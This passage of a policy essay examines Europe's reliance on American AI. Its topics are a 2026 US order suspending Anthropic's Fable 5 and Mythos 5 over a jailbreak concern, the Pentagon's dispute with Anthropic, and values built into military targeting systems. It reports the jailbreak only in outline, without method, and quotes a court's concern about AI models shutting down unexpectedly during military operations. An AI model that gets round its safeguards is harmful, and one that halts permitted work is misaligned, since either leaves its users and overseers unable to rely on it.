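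Anthropic objected that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the letter contained no details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said other public models could find the same minor flaws. It also argued that no developer could yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new frontier releases. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

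Anthropic later reported that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own small model, Haiku 4.5. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, a foreign attacker could have used the Chinese model instead, and the order did little for security while it was in force.

Some observers suspected another motive for the June order. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the company had declined to supply a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order. These events suggest a connection but do not establish why Lutnick acted. Whatever his motive, European customers could lose a service because of a dispute between an American company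 and its own government.

Lawyers also doubted that the order was valid. The main issue was whether Anthropic "exports" anything when a foreigner types a question and receives an answer. The user never obtains the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the department, wrote that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", Gizmodo reports. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left a court little time to settle the issue.

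Congress may settle it instead. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. If it became law, the next order of this kind would have a firmer legal basis.

The two models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*), and Anthropic restored it to a group of American organisations. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

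Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it said blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the US government expanded early access to important new models, dedicated staff and significant computing power for testing. Europeans therefore got back a slightly more restrictive product, on terms Anthropic had worked out with US officials.

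### The Commission's talks with Washington

The European Commission first responded on Sunday 14 June, warning against discrimination. According to *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026), its spokesman Thomas Regnier also said it was looking at the practical consequences for European users, and he accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns. So the Commission objected to how Washington had treated its partners but did not dispute the security reasoning.

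Three days later, G7 leaders met technology executives in Evian, France. Von der Leyen told them that Europe and the United States use each other's trusted technology and share an interest in safe access to the best models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. Macron led talks on a more specific remedy, releasing the most advanced models through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

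The Commission also planned to meet Anthropic in San Francisco on 18 June, and it raised the ban in Washington the following week. Henna Virkkunen said she had taken it up with the Trump administration herself, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*. Anthropic was already trying to restore access but could not do so alone, so Europeans had to persuade the American government.

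Britain asked for special treatment and had no more success. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that Downing Street requested an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". Britain was refused even though its AI Security Institute had shared its expertise with the supplier, helping to test Fable 5's safeguards before release.

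European diplomacy may have helped in private, but its effect is hard to see. Lutnick and Anthropic both attributed the end of the controls to the company's new safeguards and its promises to the US government. Mythos 5 took longer to reach European institutions, but the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing it by September.

### How much the case proves

The June suspension showed that Washington can cut its allies off from a commercial AI product in an evening, with a single letter. Before then, people could reasonably doubt that it would ever do this, or expect it to take months and a new law. Customers lost the service even though the legal basis was doubtful. The models also disappeared from the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so European customers who bought access through them lost it too.

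The episode is much weaker evidence that losing access does serious damage. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so hardly any hospital or ministry could have come to rely on it, and Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Nolan reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access, but most of them could have gone back to whatever they were using the week before. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that switching models may require new checks on data handling and performance. Those checks would be a nuisance for an office and could be worse for an organisation with a safety-critical system, but the order would have been far more harmful if Lutnick had listed every model from every American company.

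Cyber defenders had a stronger case that losing access harmed them. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so for the few partners with access, an older model was a poor substitute. They lost it for only a matter of weeks, though, and attackers outside the programme had not had it either.

The order was aimed at foreigners. Americans lost the models too, as critics of the European reaction can point out, but only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. Once the government allowed exceptions, American organisations got Mythos 5 back first.

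This side effect may also have shortened the suspension. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. A ban that hit only foreigners would have upset fewer American voters and companies. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to identify which of their users are foreign nationals. If suppliers build reliable nationality checks, Washington could repeat the order with less harm to Americans.

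Lutnick's order covered every foreign national, but Europe was not its stated target. The export rule he cited concerns military intelligence users in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, and he made no public demand of any European government. The case therefore shows that the United States can withdraw a model and will do so without sparing its allies, but it does not show Washington using AI to make Europe change a policy.

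### Ukraine, the International Criminal Court and the F-35

A pause in American support for Ukraine in March 2025 comes closer to deliberate pressure. The Trump administration halted military aid days after Trump and President Zelensky quarrelled publicly in the Oval Office. On 5 March, CIA director John Ratcliffe confirmed that the administration had also paused intelligence sharing. The satellite company Maxar then confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government platform that distributes Maxar's images. The administration resumed military aid and intelligence sharing on 11 March, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

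Those events are well documented, and American officials did not hide the connection with the peace talks. Some reports linked the pause to Ukraine's losses in Russia's Kursk region, but Russian forces were already pressing hard there, so it is difficult to say how much the missing intelligence contributed. The pause is a close parallel to losing access to a hosted AI model, because users who had lost their logins had no copy of the service to fall back on. It differs in that the service was not an AI product and Ukraine was receiving the intelligence as aid.

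Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, whereas sanctions forbid dealings with named people or bodies. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, and by early 2026 the sanctions covered eleven court officials. Americans who provide services to these officials risk up to 20 years in prison or a fine of $1 million, according to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*.

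Khan lost his Microsoft email account, but who closed it is in dispute. Quell (2025) reported in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work* that, according to court staff, Microsoft had cancelled his address and he had to move to the Swiss provider Proton. Microsoft's statement in reply said that it had "at no point" stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official from Microsoft services".

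Both statements can be true, since a company can keep serving an institution while one of its employees loses an account. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, Microsoft later apologised to a British parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the episode and asked for a correction, but it maintained that the court decides which users have access. It is fair to say that American sanctions led to the loss of Khan's account. European politicians often say that Microsoft cut off the court, but this has not been established.

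Sanctions have a clearer effect on individuals. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge under US sanctions since August 2025, cannot use most credit cards or American digital services. Corlin (2026) reports in *US sanctions turn International Criminal Court judge’s daily life into a nightmare* that Expedia cancelled his booking at a hotel in France within hours. Some banks automatically reject payments from sanctioned people, even where the law may not require it. This over-compliance is hard to prevent because companies may face prosecution for keeping a customer they should have cut off, and they lose very little by cutting off one unnecessarily.

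The EU's Blocking Statute can forbid European companies to comply with particular foreign sanctions, and the campaign group No Peace Without Justice blames the Commission for not activating it in the ICC case. Activating it might have helped Guillou with European banks, but it would have helped less with Expedia or Visa, which are American companies and would still have had to obey American law.

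The court has kept working. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, says the sanctions slowed the prosecutor's office in the first few months but have not stopped its investigations. He thinks sanctions on the whole institution, however, would bring it to a halt. The prosecutor's staff manage evidence with cloud software from the American company Relativity, and use AI to sort material that witnesses and governments submit. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it was moving from Microsoft Office to OpenDesk, open-source software from a German public company, but replacing everything else will take much longer.

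There is less evidence for the claim that Washington can disable an F-35 fighter by remote control. The rumour spread in March 2025, after the pause in aid to Ukraine. A spokesman for Hensoldt, a German defence electronics company, told the newspaper *Bild* that the "kill switch" was more than a rumour, but offered no technical proof. The American office that runs the F-35 programme denied that one exists. Belgium's chief of defence, Frederik Vansina, also said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. Outsiders cannot rule out a switch because they cannot inspect the full software, but nobody has produced public evidence of one.

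The United States could weaken Europe's F-35s without a kill switch, by withholding support. The jets depend on American software updates, a shared pool of spare parts, and mission data files that help them recognise hostile radars. American laboratories prepare or support most of those files. If the supplies stopped, the jets could still fly at first, but over the following weeks and months fewer would be fit to fly, and their pilots would have less information about the threats they faced. Washington has also withheld the aircraft themselves. In 2019, because Turkey had bought Russian air defences, the United States removed it from the F-35 programme and kept back the jets it had ordered.

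AI on a closed military network is vulnerable in much the same way as the F-35. A ministry that looks only for a hidden switch in the code could miss a contract that allows only the supplier to update the model.

### The CLOUD Act and suppliers' answers

The American law cited most often in European debates about data is the CLOUD Act of 2018. It grew out of a dispute over a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over and won on appeal, and Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court. A provider under American jurisdiction must now produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores them.

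To obtain the content of someone's messages from a European server in a criminal case, US investigators normally have to convince a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The judge then issues a warrant to the company and sometimes orders it not to tell the customer. The company can object, but the act gives it a specific right to challenge the warrant over a conflict with foreign law only if the foreign country has an agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have such agreements, and the EU opened talks on one in 2019.

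A European customer's data can therefore fall under two conflicting laws. Under Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a foreign court order can justify a transfer of personal data only if it is based on an international agreement, unless the company has another legal ground for the transfer. The company may have to choose which law to break, and a company with its headquarters and most of its assets in the United States has good reason to follow US law.

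For a defence or foreign ministry, intelligence gathering is probably a greater worry than criminal warrants. American agencies have used section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act for this, which lets them make American companies help collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each person. The EU and the United States have agreed on safeguards for personal data in the Data Privacy Framework, but the European Commission acknowledges in its CADA proposal that this framework "does not remove sovereignty concerns".

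Europe claims similar powers. Since August 2026 the EU's e-evidence rules have let authorities in one member state order a provider that offers services in the EU to produce data in criminal cases, wherever the provider stores the data. Europe therefore cannot consistently object to all extraterritorial demands. The more convincing objection is that a French citizen can vote against the government that makes European rules and challenge it in European courts, but has much less influence over Congress or an American intelligence agency.

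American suppliers' first response is often a promise to store and process European data in Europe. This can help with speed and with European data protection law, but it does not protect the data from a CLOUD Act warrant, which applies to data a supplier controls wherever it is stored. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. He said under oath that he could not, but added that it had never happened.

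Suppliers also promise to resist. In April 2025 Microsoft said it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use. Its lawyers have concluded that it only provides a technical platform, so customers must decide which of their employees have access, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. These promises have some value, particularly against a slow or badly drafted demand, but less against an order like the one in June, which gave Anthropic about 90 minutes.

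Encryption is the suppliers' best answer to concerns about data access. If the customer encrypts its files and keeps the only key on its own premises, a cloud company that receives a warrant can hand over only scrambled text. This works well for storage and backups but is harder for AI, because a model normally has to process a document unencrypted to summarise it. Some newer chips can keep data encrypted in memory and shield it from the machine's operator while the model runs, but the customer then has to trust the chip's design, which usually comes from another American company.

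How much data a foreign government can obtain also depends on how long the supplier keeps it. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can detect and study jailbreaks. This is a reasonable security measure, but a court could order the company to produce those records. A service that deletes requests immediately has much less to hand over, though its maker would find it harder to detect misuse.

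None of these data protections would have kept Fable 5 running on 12 June. Perfect encryption would have kept a customer's data secret, but the customer would still have lost access to the model at the same moment as everyone else.

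## Whose values military AI systems carry

A foreign supplier can influence how an army fights without cutting off a service or reading the army's data. The engineers who build a military AI system make many morally significant decisions, and the officers who use it may not know what those decisions were.

### How design choices carry values

A command system that ranks possible targets, for example, searches drone video, satellite images and intelligence reports for objects of military interest, sorts them into categories and scores each one. It shows an officer a list with the most urgent targets at the top, and the officer decides whether to attack. The system cannot fire anything, but it influences who gets attacked because an officer in a battle has time to study only the top of the list.

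The model behind the list learns from images that people have labelled. If most of its pictures of military lorries come from deserts, it may be bad at recognising them in a Baltic forest in winter. If the labellers marked every pick-up truck with a long object in the back as armed, the model will do the same to a farmer's truck carrying pipes.

Somebody also has to decide which categories the system looks for. "Tank" is easy to define, but "person behaving like a fighter" is much harder, because the law of war protects civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and lawyers disagree about where that begins. A system that uses such a category has one answer to that question built into its software. Leaving a category out can matter just as much, because if nobody trained the model to recognise ambulances, the officer gets no warning about them.

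The confidence threshold is the score an object needs to get onto the list. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military. With a strict threshold, the system flags 14 of the 20 and about 10 of the 980 civilian vehicles (1 per cent), so 58 per cent of the 24 vehicles on the list are military. With a looser threshold, it flags 18 of the 20 but also 49 civilian vehicles (5 per cent), so only 27 per cent of the 67 on the list are military. The looser threshold finds four more military vehicles, but it also puts 39 more civilian ones in front of an officer who may be in a hurry. Engineers can measure this trade-off, but the right setting depends on how much risk to civilians a government will accept.

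Ordering the list involves a similar judgement. If the system ranks targets by military value alone and shows expected civilian harm on a second screen, the officer considers proportionality only after settling on a target.

Human approval can mean that an officer approves each attack, or that the officer approves a type of target for the next hour and then has a few seconds to veto each strike. People also tend to accept what a machine suggests, which researchers call automation bias. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, finds that military AI leaves more room for human error and miscalculation but creates no new kinds of vulnerability. A rule that a person must approve every strike therefore protects civilians only if that person has the time and information to disagree.

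Finally, the supplier's usage terms may forbid some uses, and its updates can change any of the earlier choices. For example, if the supplier retrains the model and the new version tends to give higher scores, more civilian vehicles will reach the list even though the army hasn't changed its threshold.

How far the buyer can control all this depends on the contract. The law firm CMS's *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026) notes that defence procurement law shapes testing duties, audit rights and control over updates. For a closed product bought off the shelf, a typical division would be:

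| Choice | What a European buyer can usually do | What usually stays with the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Test the system on its own images | Which data to use and how to label them |
| Target categories | Switch existing categories on or off | How the model recognises each category |
| Confidence threshold | Raise or lower it | How the model calculates the score |
| Ranking | Adjust some priorities | The underlying formula |
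| Human approval | Decide in its own orders who approves what | What the screen shows, and how prominently |
| Usage terms | Negotiate them, or buy elsewhere | The first draft, and often the last word |
| Updates | Test and refuse them, if the contract allows | What they change and when they arrive |

The buyer has much more control over a system's settings than over the underlying model, but testing can partly make up for this. An army with enough pictures of ambulances and people who know how to run the test can discover that a model misses ambulances without having the training data. Testing is less useful for conditions that nobody thought to include.

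If the system fails to recognise ambulances, the likely cause is poor data rather than foreign values, since American and German engineers would presumably both want it to recognise them. Differences in values are more likely to appear in the threshold, the harder categories and the approval rules, where competent people can disagree. European buyers can usually control the threshold and the approval rules.

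States have less control over the values a military AI system carries when they share it with allies. Oktenli (2026) argues in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question* that NATO has largely solved the engineering problem of making allied machines work together, but has not settled who has authority over them. If two allies use the same system to find and attack targets, and one permits strikes that the other would forbid, it is unclear whose threshold applies and who is accountable. Oktenli wants each state to declare its threshold in machine-readable form before the allies put a shared system into service. That would expose the disagreement before a war, although the allies would still have to decide what happens when their thresholds conflict.

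### NATO's principles and the American turn

NATO members have agreed on these matters only in general terms. Their strategy lists six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability means, among other things, that people can switch a system off if it behaves in unintended ways. By November 2025, the allies had not turned the principles into a doctrine telling forces how to apply them in operations (Defense Tech Insights, *No, NATO Did Not Quietly Publish an AI Doctrine Today*, 2025), so two armies could follow all six and still choose very different thresholds.

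In its November 2026 brief, ICDS draws on a US presidential memorandum and a Pentagon strategy to argue that even this general agreement has weakened. According to the brief, the memorandum urges the armed forces to adopt frontier AI faster and to protect American models from China, and the strategy echoes these aims and highlights a cultural gap with Europe. In this account, the United States increasingly prioritises speed, while Europe concentrates on safe, transparent and accountable use.

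The Pentagon strategy supports much of this. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth set out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted soldiers to have new models within 30 days of their public release, and a board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. One of his seven leading projects would develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", which covers systems like the one that ranks targets. Under a heading that rejects "utopian idealism", he told officials to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

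However, the cultural gap with Europe is ICDS's inference. Hegseth's strategy never mentions Europe and refers to allies only as a source of access, capabilities and investment. It also can't have echoed the presidential memorandum, because Trump signed that five months later.

Trump's memorandum fits the ICDS account less well. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders faster adoption and better protection of American models, but it refers to adversaries and competitors without naming China. It also requires that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, calls for common testing methods, and keeps commanders accountable for meeting their legal obligations. These provisions closely match three of NATO's principles (lawfulness, accountability and reliability), and "controllability" is close to governability. Neither American document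 requires explainability. On bias, NATO was concerned with unfair or distorted results, while Hegseth is concerned with "ideological tuning", which he associates with diversity policies.

So the claim that Washington cast aside many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy is fair for Hegseth's text but too strong for Trump's memorandum. EPIC, an American privacy group, describes the memorandum's references to constitutional rights and privacy as lip service in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The passages on privacy and civil liberties protect American citizens, a limit that matters more to Europeans than to EPIC.

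Rules on autonomous weapons will be a better test than either document. A 2023 Pentagon directive, as summarised by the Department of War, requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever these weapons use force. Trump ordered an update within 90 days, which set a deadline of early September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and no new version seems to have appeared since. Hegseth has meanwhile proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials were working to near-term deadlines for it by December.

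Congress is moving partly in the other direction. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a draft that would write the human judgment rule into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Senator Gallego's office asked Hegseth whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on autonomous weapons, and what would protect civilians in countries that host the weapons. European governments with American bases have an interest in the answers. American policy could therefore move back towards NATO's principles under another Congress or president, but a weapon bought this year may stay in service for decades, through several such changes.

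ICDS also overstates how settled Europe is. Csernatoni (2026), in *Europe Needs a Strategy for Its Turn to New Defense Tech*, reports that the European Commission describes its approach to defence innovation as a shift towards speed, low costs and adaptivity. The difference in emphasis is real, but some of it may be because European forces have had less AI to deploy quickly.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

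Hegseth's instruction about usage policies soon led to a confrontation with Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. Hegseth wanted contracts to permit any lawful use. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept. Amodei refused a day before the deadline.

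Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, although he could have ended the contract and bought from a competitor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) notes that officials normally reserve this power for foreign adversaries. He formalized the decision on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Trump banned the company across the government, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with it.

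Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. Its lawyer argued in court that a government that distrusts a model can simply decline to buy it. The government replied that it faced a "very real prospect of new red lines" and had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). A new restriction could disrupt an operation that an army had planned around a model.

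The courts have split over Hegseth's two designations. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of them, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's ban and the order to contractors. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

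Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's models out of its systems, but the wider bans remain blocked.

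A supplier's ethical terms give European governments weak protection, because they last only as long as the supplier can afford to keep them. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and competitors will have noticed. Trump's June memorandum adds to the pressure by directing agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

Although Anthropic was the most restrictive party in the dispute, its clause on surveillance covered only Americans and gave Europeans no protection.

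The Pentagon's case against Anthropic also closely resembles Europe's case for autonomy. In the June memorandum, the White House says that companies must not be able to disable, degrade or materially change a military AI system without the government's approval, and it criticises dependence on single suppliers. In his January strategy, Hegseth asks for systems with replaceable parts, which other companies can work on without the main contractor's help. The American government is using contracts and procurement law to prevent a private company from deciding how its forces may fight. A European defence minister could make most of the same demands, but would have less bargaining power over an American supplier and no authority over its government.

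It is less clear that the dispute makes American AI more dangerous for Europe to buy. Usage terms restrict the customer, so a European army gains freedom if a supplier drops its ban on autonomous weapons, and it can still keep the ban in its own orders. Europeans do lose a safeguard if they were counting on the supplier to restrain an ally or their own government. They would have more reason to worry if suppliers trained models differently to satisfy the Pentagon and then sold the same models in Europe, but no public evidence from the dispute shows this happening.

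What counts as "any lawful use" also depends on whose law applies. All EU members have ratified the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which sets detailed rules for protecting civilians and requires legal reviews of new weapons. The United States has not, although it accepts many of the same rules as customary law and reviews weapons under its own policy. A product that American lawyers have cleared may therefore need another review in Europe. CMS recommends repeating the review whenever a targeting system's functions change materially, which would be difficult if new models arrived every few weeks.

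### Maven, Arcadia and Palantir

Maven, an American military system closely associated with the software company Palantir, is a well-known real counterpart to the ranking system described earlier. It combines drone footage, satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports, and its software identifies possible targets. NATO bought a version, and the alliance's communications agency announced in April 2025 that it would serve Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for NATO's military operations.

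NATO has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the system its staff can inspect or change. Even if the staff had full control, Oktenli's problem would remain, because the headquarters serves 32 governments and no single European government could choose the system's thresholds.

Robert Brüll, who runs the German defence supplier FibreCoat, writes in Defence Matters that the French government has chosen to trial Arcadia, a battlefield command system similar to Maven but built by French companies. He argues that whoever owns the code, the architecture or the encryption keys effectively owns the system, and he wants the rest of Europe to support the French approach. Brüll sells to European forces and would benefit from the policy he recommends. A trial also doesn't show that a system works across a whole army, so Arcadia is stronger evidence of what France wants than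 of what European companies can deliver.

Brüll would accept American products if they came "with the keys in the ignition", meaning that American companies would have to make, store and maintain them in Europe. He doubts that they will agree. His position suggests that control matters more to him than a supplier's nationality. With Arcadia's code, the French army could examine how the model calculates its scores and retrain it on the army's own images, as could any army with the same rights over Maven.

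Other European decisions on Palantir do not follow a single pattern:

- The British defence ministry announced a partnership with the company in September 2025, under which Palantir planned to invest up to £1.5 billion in the UK.
- France's domestic intelligence agency has used Palantir's software since 2016 and renewed its contract for three years in December 2025, so the French state was extending one dependence on Palantir not long before it tested a way to avoid another.
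- In Switzerland, the magazine *Republik* reported in December 2025 that army experts had advised looking for alternatives, partly because they could not rule out American access to the data. Palantir disputed the reporting.

The French renewal is probably the most informative of these, because France has argued for autonomy longer than any other country in Europe and its intelligence agency still judged that it needed the American product. Even a government that wants to replace such software needs years to do it.

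The values most at issue in the Swiss decision were privacy and secrecy, which concern access to data. Public debate about Palantir often confuses data access with how a system selects targets. A European company could solve the access problem by keeping all the data in Europe and still build a ranking system that puts too many civilians on the target list.

### European ownership and European limits

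That possibility is the main objection to the argument from values. European ownership changes who makes the choices, but those people may still choose badly, and EU law requires less of them than many people assume.

CMS explains that the AI Act's exemption for military, defence and national security systems depends on a system's purpose. The act does not apply to image-recognition software that an army uses only to find enemy vehicles, but it may apply if border police use the same software to watch a frontier. The supplier's nationality makes no difference, so a company in Munich that sells only to armies has no more duties under the act than one in California. Clapp reports that some experts expect the act to influence future debate on military AI, but that influence would not be legally binding.

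The law of war binds European armies whatever they buy, and data protection law may apply where a system processes personal data. In April 2026 the Commission announced €1.07 billion for another 57 projects under the European Defence Fund. The EU's most specific limit is that this fund's money cannot be spent on weapons that attack people without meaningful human control. A national government that pays for a weapon itself does not have to meet that condition. The rule also concerns strikes against individuals, so it is arguable whether it covers a weapon that selects vehicles with people inside.

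Beyond these gaps, Csernatoni writes that the EU is paying for a rapid turn to defence technology without a clear account of the wars it is preparing for or "the political limits it seeks to preserve". The EU protects fundamental rights in civilian AI while it speeds up military innovation under a different logic. She warns that Europe could acquire forces able to fight at machine speed before it has decided what human judgement and accountability it wants to defend.

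She considers Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers a vulnerability but full self-sufficiency unaffordable. She wants the EU to identify which sensitive functions need European models and where trusted partners are the better option. She objects to governments building first and discussing limits later, because by then engineers and procurement officers will have made many of the choices.

Supporters of European AI can reply that ownership makes limits enforceable once governments agree on them. A European parliament can require a domestic supplier to keep records, open its code to inspectors or remove a target category. If the company refuses, courts can fine it and seize its documents. An American supplier can accept the same duties in a contract, and the customer can sue or stop paying if the supplier breaks them. But if the American government gives a conflicting order, the supplier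 will probably obey it, as Anthropic did in June.

This reply is strongest for choices that normally stay with the supplier, such as training data, how scores are calculated and what updates contain. It is weaker for settings an army already controls. A court can also restrict how a system is used without any power over its supplier. In 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that state laws in Hesse and Hamburg gave the police too much freedom to analyse personal data automatically, which Hesse did with Palantir's software.

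The Anthropic dispute also shows that a government can use its authority over a supplier to remove limits on how its AI is used, as well as to impose them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, writes that the dispute could not have happened this way in Europe. That is true at least of the EU itself, which has no defence minister who could bar a company from military work. But a national government under threat might well press a domestic supplier to drop its restrictions, and the supplier might find it harder to refuse than Anthropic did, because the government would be its main customer. If European voters and courts found out, they would have a better chance of stopping that government than they have of influencing the Pentagon.

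Enforcement would also fall mainly to one country. If Estonia bought Arcadia, French inspectors could examine the company and French courts could give it orders, while Estonia would rely on its contract, much as it would with an American supplier. The two countries share EU courts and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, but the most obvious common rulebook, the AI Act, exempts military AI. EU governments could write separate rules for it, but they would first have to agree on the limits, and several insist that such decisions are national. If each country set its own limits, their systems might also become harder to use together. The GLOBSEC US Foundation's *AI and Allied Defence* warns that the greatest risk in the separate efforts of NATO and the EU is an unmanaged split that leaves the allies less ready for a crisis.

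## How dependence weakens Europe's hand in disputes

A government that can cut off an AI service may benefit from that power without using it. If European ministers expect to lose the service in a dispute, they may drop a policy the other government dislikes, or never propose it.

### Control of the hubs

Political scientists use the term weaponised interdependence for a state's use of its control over a hub in a global network to spy on others or cut them off. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that globalisation often concentrates power, whereas liberal scholars had expected it to spread power because countries that trade with each other all have something to lose. Banks join the payment network that other banks already use, and none wants to be the first to leave, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. Companies build these hubs for profit, but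 a government with authority over them can use them against other countries.

A state that controls a hub in an international network can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also limit or punish other people's use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international payments, has served both purposes. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that were under EU sanctions.

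To use a hub on its territory against other countries, a government needs laws and agencies that can give the hub orders. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, but according to Farrell and Newman, the EU could control it only when all member states agreed on sanctions, because Europe's financial regulation was fragmented. The United States, by contrast, had a Treasury office that specialised in sanctions. The hub must also be hard to avoid. Oil is a poor weapon by this standard because the market has many sellers and no single point of control.

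Hosted frontier models meet these conditions fairly well. A few companies supply them, most of the leading ones are American, and the US Commerce Department can give those companies orders. In 2019 Farrell and Newman thought that Washington could spy through American internet companies but lacked the institutions to make them cut other countries off. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models suggests that export controls can now force such a cutoff, if the courts accept them. Open-weight models meet the conditions less well, because nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded.

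In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage it gives the stronger side. States can also gain that advantage through market power, which Farrell and Newman distinguish from control of a hub. A country with many customers uses market power when it threatens to keep foreign sellers out, and tariffs are a form of it. A European AI model could protect a government against the loss of an American one, but it would not help a steelmaker facing an American tariff.

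### When giving way is cheaper

Whatever the threat, a simple rule is that a government should defend a position worth v if v is greater than p × c, where p is the chance that the other side retaliates and c is the harm the retaliation would do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values a privacy rule at 10 units and its supplier's home government wants the rule removed.

| Situation | p | c | Expected cost (p × c) | Choice when v = 10 |
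|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback | 0.3 | 40 | 12 | Give way |
| Fallback ready | 0.3 | 25 | 7.5 | Stand firm |
| No fallback, better relations | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | Stand firm |

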